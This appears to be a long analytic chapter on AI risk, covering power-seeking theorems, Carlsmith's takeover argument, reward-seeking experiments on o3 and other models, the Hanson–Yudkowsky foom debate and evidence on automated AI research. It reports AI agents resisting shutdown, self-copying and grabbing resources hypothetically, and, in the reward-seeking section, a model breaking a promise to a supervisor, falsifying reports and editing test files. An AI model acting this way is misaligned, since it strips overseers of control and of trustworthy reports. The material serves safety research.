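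Where developers can't remove an ability, they can restrict access to it. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect hacking requests to Fable 5 and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so users get roughly that model's performance on these tasks. Such safeguards are imperfect. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests while answering 99% of the safe ones. The safeguards also work only while the company runs the model itself. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro's weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Moonshot defends the release by saying that its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that defenders benefit from open access too.

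If a dangerous skill does not depend on broad competence, a careful developer can more easily remove it from a general model or leave it out. This would not end the threat, because a reckless developer could also build a small model with that skill and little else.

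## Power-seeking theorems and how much generality they need

A developer can try to filter virology out of the training text because particular documents cover it. Power-seeking may not depend on particular documents, since an agent could work out for itself that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.

### The argument of Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He predicted that without special precautions the robot would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do these things because it can't win games while switched off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. The prediction does not depend on the robot having a survival instinct or disliking people.

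In 2012 Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, instrumental convergence. His list of widely useful means includes survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. His standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed that goal, the world would end up with fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many, if not all, of these means are forms of power.

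Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to have good goals, and we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing what its goals are.

Critics such as Yann LeCun replied that this projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

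### What Turner and colleagues proved

Their model of an environment has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each state that an action can lead to. A reward function R gives every state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step, and one with γ close to 1 cares almost as much about the distant future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. The power of a state s is

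POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from s, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent can no longer influence the reward for its current state. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals.

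Turner and colleagues compare two sets of options, where the larger set contains everything in the smaller one after some states swap labels. They prove that the larger set gives at least as much power for most reward functions, and that under some further conditions, moving towards it is also optimal for most of them. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, if you shuffle which states receive which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

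Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and has other states it could remain in, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in this sense.

### A fork with shutdown on one side

A small example shows where the result comes from. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a hall with k rooms, any of which the agent can enter and stay in for good. It cares only about where it ends up. We draw a utility for each of the k + 1 final outcomes independently from one continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and the probability that staying on is better than shutdown is

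P = k / (k + 1)

| Rooms open if the agent stays on | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

Shuffling a single reward function gives the same answer. Suppose shutdown and three rooms are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is best in the other 18, or 75%.

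If each utility in this example is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. An agent in a hall with three rooms has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three draws.

The result also depends on the agent looking ahead. With γ = 0, the agent compares only the hall with shutdown, so it is equally likely to prefer either one, no matter how many rooms lie beyond the hall.

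The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, but trained systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to such systems. They also conjecture, without proving it, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

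### Why a chess engine does not avoid shutdown

The theorems do not require a general agent. One of Turner and colleagues' examples is the video game Pac-Man. Whatever reward function we start with, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most of its shuffled versions, because a living player can still reach thousands of configurations, while a dead one is stuck with the final screen. A program that knows nothing except Pac-Man could meet the conditions of the theorem, but it would be avoiding death in the game, not trying to keep the computer from being switched off.

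A chess engine is in the same position. Its states are arrangements of pieces and its actions are legal moves. Extra pieces and room to move help with almost any aim on the board, so engines play for both, which is instrumental convergence within chess. But only outcomes the agent can represent and reach count towards k. Being switched off is not one of them, however strong the engine becomes, because no arrangement of pieces represents a technician pulling the plug and no legal move would prevent it.

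Omohundro's robot could play worse chess than Stockfish and still be dangerous, because it plans over a world that contains computers, people and the robot itself, and it can act on that world. The argument needs generality in the sense of this broader world model and range of actions. Unlike a program trained only on protein structures, a language model learns much of this world model in pretraining, because the text describes companies, computer networks and AI systems that people switch off.

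Breadth also gives an agent more possible outcomes, since an agent that can write programs, earn money and persuade people can reach more futures than one that can do only one of these. But in the example above, going from one room to nine raises the probability by 40 percentage points, while going from 99 to 999 raises it by less than one. Once an agent can represent shutdown and has a few alternatives to it, further breadth adds little to its reason for staying on, although it may make resistance more likely to succeed.

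### Carlsmith's conditions

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about systems that have advanced capability, plan as agents and have strategic awareness. The table compares these conditions with what the argument about the fork requires.

| What the argument requires | Why | Carlsmith's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Without preferences among outcomes, there is no reason to keep them available | Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives |
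| Planning ahead | A short-sighted agent ignores what lies beyond the next step | Agentic planning |
| Strategic awareness | The agent has to represent shutdown and what would prevent it | Strategic awareness: its plans rest on a reasonably accurate model of what power over people would bring |
| Wide means of action | An agent that cannot affect the outcome has nothing to choose | Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as research, hacking or persuasion |

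The two lists match closely, and neither includes universality. Carlsmith's capability condition covers only some powerful tasks, so a system could meet it with a few strong skills and enough breadth to connect them into a plan. Adaptability would help, because people would respond to whatever the system did, but it is not a separate condition. The system could use a common mechanism or many modules. A general factor is not on the list either, because it describes a population, not a single system. A collection of services could have all the necessary skills and still not meet the conditions if no part of it planned as an agent.

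Carlsmith's conditions specify which systems his argument covers. The argument has six premises, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats it as the leading version of the case. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
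| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The instrumental convergence thesis supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking, so the estimate would be much lower if the thesis were false or too weak.

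### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks the thesis is too weak to support the argument for catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument requires the third and strongest claim, that these agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

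Money, for example, is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Very few people who want more money or influence want to rule the world. An agent with several goals may likewise regard power as useful but refuse to do what is needed to get it.

Defenders of the argument usually answer that AI agents will not share these scruples, because training often gives a system goals that its developers did not intend. In one experiment, a program trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and in settings with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but notes that many involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible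 moral reasons. He argues that a system that understands human instructions this well is less likely to misread them catastrophically.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it can tell right from wrong in an extreme case. The answer is weaker evidence about what a system would do under pressure, because a system can know what people want and still act against it. But Thorstad is right that a small misalignment does not imply a catastrophic one. Anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why the goals that training produces would outweigh everything else the system has learned to value.

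He also objects that the theorems' result, a tendency to avoid shutdown, explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why the agent would try. This objection is too strict, since an agent that prevents people from switching it off has already taken some power from them. But disabling one switch is far from disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues connect the two only through their conjecture about resources.

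### Which goals to count

The 99% in the example depends on the choice of distribution. If the agent doesn't care which of the 99 rooms it ends up in, the rooms share a single utility, shutdown has another, and the probability that staying on is better falls to 50%. The probability therefore depends on how many futures the agent values differently, which we can't know without knowing something about its goals.

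Thorstad makes a similar point with a place he calls Dreamland. People let an agent permanently enter a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, instead of switching it off. If Dreamland has 9,900 states and there are still 99 rooms, Dreamland contains the best outcome with probability 9,900/9,999, or about 99%. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

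One could answer that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad is sympathetic to this answer, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. The argument can still apply to an agent with goals in the outside world, such as winning games or earning money, because staying switched on helps with those goals and counting sheep does not. But the argument then relies on an assumption about the agent's goals, and counting states was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

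The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the choice of distribution more systematically in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks which choices become more likely than others. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve existing desires, and to keep more choices available for later, but no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says disempowering humans might even reduce the agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow's results support part of the thesis, but he concludes that they give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

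Thorstad's last objection is that no agent acts on shuffled versions of its own goals. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, one of the two possible shuffles favours robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list raises the share of shuffles that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor AI training selects values at random.

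This objection is a persuasive reason not to use the theorems as a forecast, because they describe what would follow if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, and developers do know something. But the objection doesn't show that training will produce goals that favour shutdown when people want it. Researchers have to examine what training does to find out whether it will.

### When the prediction has force

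Tarsney defends a more modest version of the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome and rules out no utility function, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He describes each option by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

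If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, the random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the extra lotteries extend the choice in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually meets one of these conditions, because an agent that stays on can always do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by being off. Gaining free information does too, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

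But most real decisions involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict what a random agent will prefer. A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. Agents that are easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the others, prefer the first option because it lets them rule out the only bad outcome. Agents that are hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, prefer the second because it gives them a 1/2 chance of the outcome they want instead of 1/3.

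| Expected utility | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is easy to please | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Agent that is hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The agents want different kinds of power, so we can't tell which option a random agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would want this power, whatever its goals, but whether it tries to get it depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose success is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.2 from leaving things as they are should gamble if its chance of success is above 20%, while an agent that expects 0.9 should gamble only if its chance is above 90%.

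This gives capability a larger role than Turner's theorems do. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have many rivals. It would be more useful for predicting what a system far ahead of everyone else would do, which is one reason people who expect sudden gains in capability worry more. Such a system would need a wide range of ways to act, but not competence at every task.

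One agent can also have more power without others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping that one of them suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so the risk to people depends on how much an AI agent's goals conflict with theirs.

### Two senses of intelligence

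Philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument for catastrophe goes wrong at an earlier point. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), they reduce it to the two premises that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

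The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, taken much further. Humans can think about their goals as well as how to achieve them, and sometimes decide that a goal is not worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the two premises use different senses of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow. If they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon argue, at least one of them is false. To be superintelligent in the relevant way, a machine would have to be able to question its goals, and it might then abandon a goal such as making paperclips. They accept that an instrumentally intelligent AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

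Defenders can reply that one sense of "intelligence" is enough for both premises. Bostrom's 2012 paper defines intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent far better than humans at these things across many domains could outmanoeuvre them without ever questioning its goals. Chess engines beat champions without evaluating whether chess is worth playing, although outmanoeuvring people in the wider world would take a much broader range of skills.

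The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument against Müller and Cannon in a paper. He argued that a machine can reflect on its goals and still keep them. A paperclip maximiser could follow every argument in moral philosophy and predict which ones would convince a human. But it would need some standard to decide whether another goal was better, and by its current standard a change would be worse because it would mean fewer paperclips.

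This reply takes a side in an old dispute. David Hume held that reason can tell us how to get what we want but cannot by itself tell us what to want. Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone can show some aims to be wrong. If Kant was right, a fully rational machine might give up a terrible goal. But that would be reassuring only if developers could not build a capable machine that was less than fully rational in this way, which Müller and Cannon's argument does not show.

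The argument does not change the meaning of "intelligence" if it uses the word for broad skill at prediction and planning throughout, though careless versions may. Müller and Cannon's definition of general intelligence also includes an ability to question one's goals, but none of the five senses of "general" includes that ability, and power-seeking does not require it.

### Whether training produces motives that hold across tasks

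If training does not draw goals at random, it matters which goals it produces. A model that has learned a separate habit for each task may have no goal that it pursues in all of them. Reinforcement learning could produce a goal that spans tasks, because in every task a program or model, called the grader, scores the attempts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

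Such a model is hard to identify. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

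gap = R(grader likes f, leadership dislikes f) − R(grader dislikes f, leadership likes f)

where R is how often a copy shows feature f, such as double quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Further versions set the grader against users or against fictional European laws.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to everything in the documents.

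They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

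The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports. In one transcript, selected by the researchers as an example, the late model recalled that leadership regarded a broken promise as a serious failure. It then promised not to use the file editor and used it. This counts against Thorstad's suggestion that systems that understand people well will also do what people intend, although breaking such a promise is far from a catastrophe.

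Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. In one test of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

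These results come from a single o3 run and mostly short programming tasks. Even among those tasks the increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt by a student on a training course to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The student did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so both results could be right. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their method took a lot of adjustment, and that a negative result with a new model could mean the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs.

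The o3 experiment varied the amount of training, not its diversity, so the case that diversity matters is still mostly theoretical. A trick such as editing test files works only in tasks that have test files, whereas working out what the grader will reward can help in any task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough diversity, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

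A motive can spread in this way without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track the process. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the attempt's success, w̄ is the average success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and success tend to go together. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.05 and the average success is 0.5, so if training copied the successful attempts, the trait's frequency would rise from 50% to 60% after one round and to about 69% after two. In a small simulation, the equation closely tracked the frequency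 of a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait spread when it went along with success, declined when it went along with failure, and could not spread if no attempt showed it.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments about those pressures quantitatively. To test the effect of task variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure reward-seeking on tasks that none of the copies had seen.

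Reward-seeking is not the same as power-seeking, and none of these experiments gave a model a chance to gather resources or avoid shutdown. But a motive that operates in every task is the sort of goal the power-seeking argument requires, and training can produce one unintentionally. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case a reward-seeking model might try to control the process that assigns its rewards. Besides guessing what the grader rewards, it would then have to know where the grader runs and who can change it, and have some means of reaching it.

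## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and automated AI research

The case for expecting AI systems to seek power is strongest when one system is far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could get that far ahead by improving itself, which they called "foom". In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley trace the argument from the blog Overcoming Bias to a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014.

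### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote closing essays. In his, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would become far more capable than anything else around within weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He expected this to happen in a single project because he thought a few deep insights into general intelligence would be enough. His evidence was that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. That left evolution too little time to add much new machinery to the human brain, so he inferred that a few changes to a general design had made an enormous difference.

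Yudkowsky's other argument was that an AI redesigning itself would improve the system doing the redesign, whereas scientists improve their tools while their brains stay the same. He thought that such a process would either stall or accelerate explosively, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Suppose that an AI does all the research on its own design, that its first doubling in ability takes 12 months, and that each doubling makes it work twice as fast. Later doublings also take more work, because the easy discoveries come first.

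| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

The times in the top row add up to less than 48 months however many doublings there are, so ability would grow without limit within four years if nothing else slowed it. Only the middle row stays steady forever, as Yudkowsky said, but growth can look steady for a long time without being exactly steady. If each doubling took 1.9 times as much work as the one before, the eleventh would still take about seven months. An AI also has to wait for experiments to run, so doubling its ability may not double the speed of its research.

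### Hanson's case for spread-out progress

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent many things and each invention helps with the next. In a later summary of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson predicts a transition lasting about a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could bring about such a transition alone.

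Hanson compared Yudkowsky's AI to a company with tools for improving its own tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s with a team that used its own software to write better software. The team produced important inventions but never outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback was too weak because Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains that did the hardest thinking.

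They also disagreed about how much AI progress depends on accumulating knowledge. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. He agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture. If this is right, no insight can replace the slow work of gathering knowledge, and competitors can share that work or trade its results.

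Yudkowsky proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would pass this test, since its moves do not depend on what anyone calls the pieces. He thought Cyc would be left with little more than simple mathematics, because its symbols for real things meant something only to the people who read them.

Hanson has since kept to his position. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier Go programs by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could replace a great deal of human knowledge. Hanson answered that one tool's success at one task is little evidence about how many tools a system needs for most tasks.

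In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson argued that people can seldom work out how to control a technology before they have concrete examples of it. Nobody in the year 1000, for instance, could have planned usefully for cars. That same year he objected that foom requires an unusual "lumpiness", in which one advance brings a huge gain. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his observation that machine-learning systems were similar in ability and improving gradually. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) adds that foom would need three things that are each rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long.

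### Ruthenis's threshold

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, defended Yudkowsky's side in 2023 with a stronger premise, that generality is all-or-nothing. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. A Turing-complete computer can imitate every other computer, while one that falls just short can't. Ruthenis argued that human thought has crossed a similar threshold, because people can form a new concept, such as a market, treat it as an object, and build further concepts out of it. Limited memory slows them down, but he thinks no subject is permanently beyond them. Even if he is right that people can represent any pattern, Belot's results limit which patterns a learner can find from data.

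He thought the language models of 2023 had not crossed the threshold. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1, it can use the new variable in a calculation, but he attributed this to a ready-made procedure with a slot for any name. A large enough collection of such procedures could look like general intelligence without being able to produce a new procedure.

On this view, an AI cannot do original science until it crosses the threshold, and after that it could invent new ways to deceive people even if its developers had removed the old ones. Nobody could therefore build a brilliant engineer that was unable to scheme. Safety methods that worked on earlier systems would fail when developers needed them, and developers might get no warning, because a weak general system and a strong specialised one can behave alike.

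In the comments, one reader pointed out that Turing-completeness is a very low threshold, which extremely simple systems meet, and that there is no higher level of it. If generality is similar, AI systems may have had it for decades, with all later progress coming from more knowledge and computing power. Ruthenis replied that he meant the ability to plan with any concept one can construct, which takes more than the ability to compute. Without such a threshold, he would expect animals such as octopuses to succeed through behaviour that no human could understand. The reader answered that animals and the universe did start out incomprehensible to humans, and that people came to understand them by accumulating knowledge over a long time. This is close to Hanson's view.

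Another reader accepted that there is a threshold but denied that it would cause a jump. The reader argued that the skills a system needs to cross the threshold can grow smoothly, and that the new feedback loop would add to existing ones, such as people using AI to build better AI.

A third reader offered a formula that shows how both sides could be partly right. If each idea leads on average to r further ideas, one idea eventually produces a total of

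1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99, and it has no limit when r reaches 1. Because the totals are already large just below 1, people measuring them would see the threshold coming. Growth just above 1 can also be slow. In the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky himself used as a comparison in 2008, each split atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. The reaction doubled about every two minutes, so the physicists had time to shut it down.

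Ruthenis's claim that nothing lies between a system that cannot do original research and one that threatens human survival now looks wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Ruthenis could reply that the agents only recombined known ideas. But the one clear proof of originality he proposes is inventing a new field of science, which he concedes most humans could not do.

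### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that when an AI becomes capable in unfamiliar domains, the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over equally well. He argues that experience corrects false beliefs and bad plans in every domain, but does not correct bad values in the same way. His example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. The abilities humans evolved on the savannah were later enough for spaceflight, but the aim of leaving descendants did not carry over, as the invention of contraception shows.

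The researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the human leap came largely from culture. Once people began to pass on what they learned, knowledge could build up far faster than genes changed. AI developers already train models on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect a second such leap. Developers can also retrain a model when it misbehaves, correcting its behavior more precisely than evolution could.

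In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that alignment can generalize surprisingly far beyond the training cases. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. But training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. This is the shallow kind of alignment Soares warned about, and whether it occurred depended on the training method.

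Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in his December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was describing experience with many training efforts, so his view is probably a better guide to ordinary results than the work of Kutasov and colleagues, which showed what a well-chosen method can achieve.

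Testing Soares's claim requires comparing the two kinds of generalisation, and neither source does this. The transfer experiments with mathematics and programming gave mixed results, so capabilities do not always generalise far either. Researchers could train one model on skills and values in the same few domains, then measure how quickly each fades as the test tasks become less familiar. They would also have to repeat the measurement as models improve, because Soares worries mainly about what happens during a large gain in ability.

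### What self-improvement requires

Rapid self-improvement starts with skill at AI research, which is a single domain. A system could begin the process without knowing how to negotiate or design a protein. Computers can also check many AI research results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

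Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's answer better in 51% of comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample included only moments at which researchers had chosen badly, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

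Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if AI never learns to choose good problems. Most advances in AI come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at this work. Hanson also believes that progress consists mostly of small improvements, and he used this as an argument against foom. If AI research works this way, a sudden jump is less likely, but the research is also easier to automate, because a system can speed it up without any deep insight into intelligence.

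Automated AI research becomes dangerous when it produces systems with skills such as hacking or persuasion. The AI doing the research does not need these skills, just as the people who trained models to outscore virologists did not need to be virologists. Its successors would gain the skills as a by-product in the "deep" world but would need separate training for each in the "contingent" one. This threat model requires only the successors to have broad skills, and even they could consist of many modules.

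### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. They compared the current rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

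| Estimate | Current rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models is not the cause. But it concludes that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

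METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of what caused the acceleration. The public figures also cover well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024 and warns that work whose results are hard to check may not have sped up as much.

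Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour AI must be supplying. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from growth in training compute plus improvements in methods. If each contributes 1 unit a year, the total is 2. Doubling the total to 4 without faster growth in compute means that methods must contribute 3 units, three times as much as before. Discovering better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

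research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the output without extra compute therefore takes nine times the labour. The multiple is lower if methods started out contributing a larger share, and Cotra's range is roughly 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to about 10 because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

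The calculation is very sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, methods would have to contribute 1.8 units, and the required labour would be only about 3.2 times as much. The calculation also assumes that extra labour caused the whole acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the acceleration happened because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

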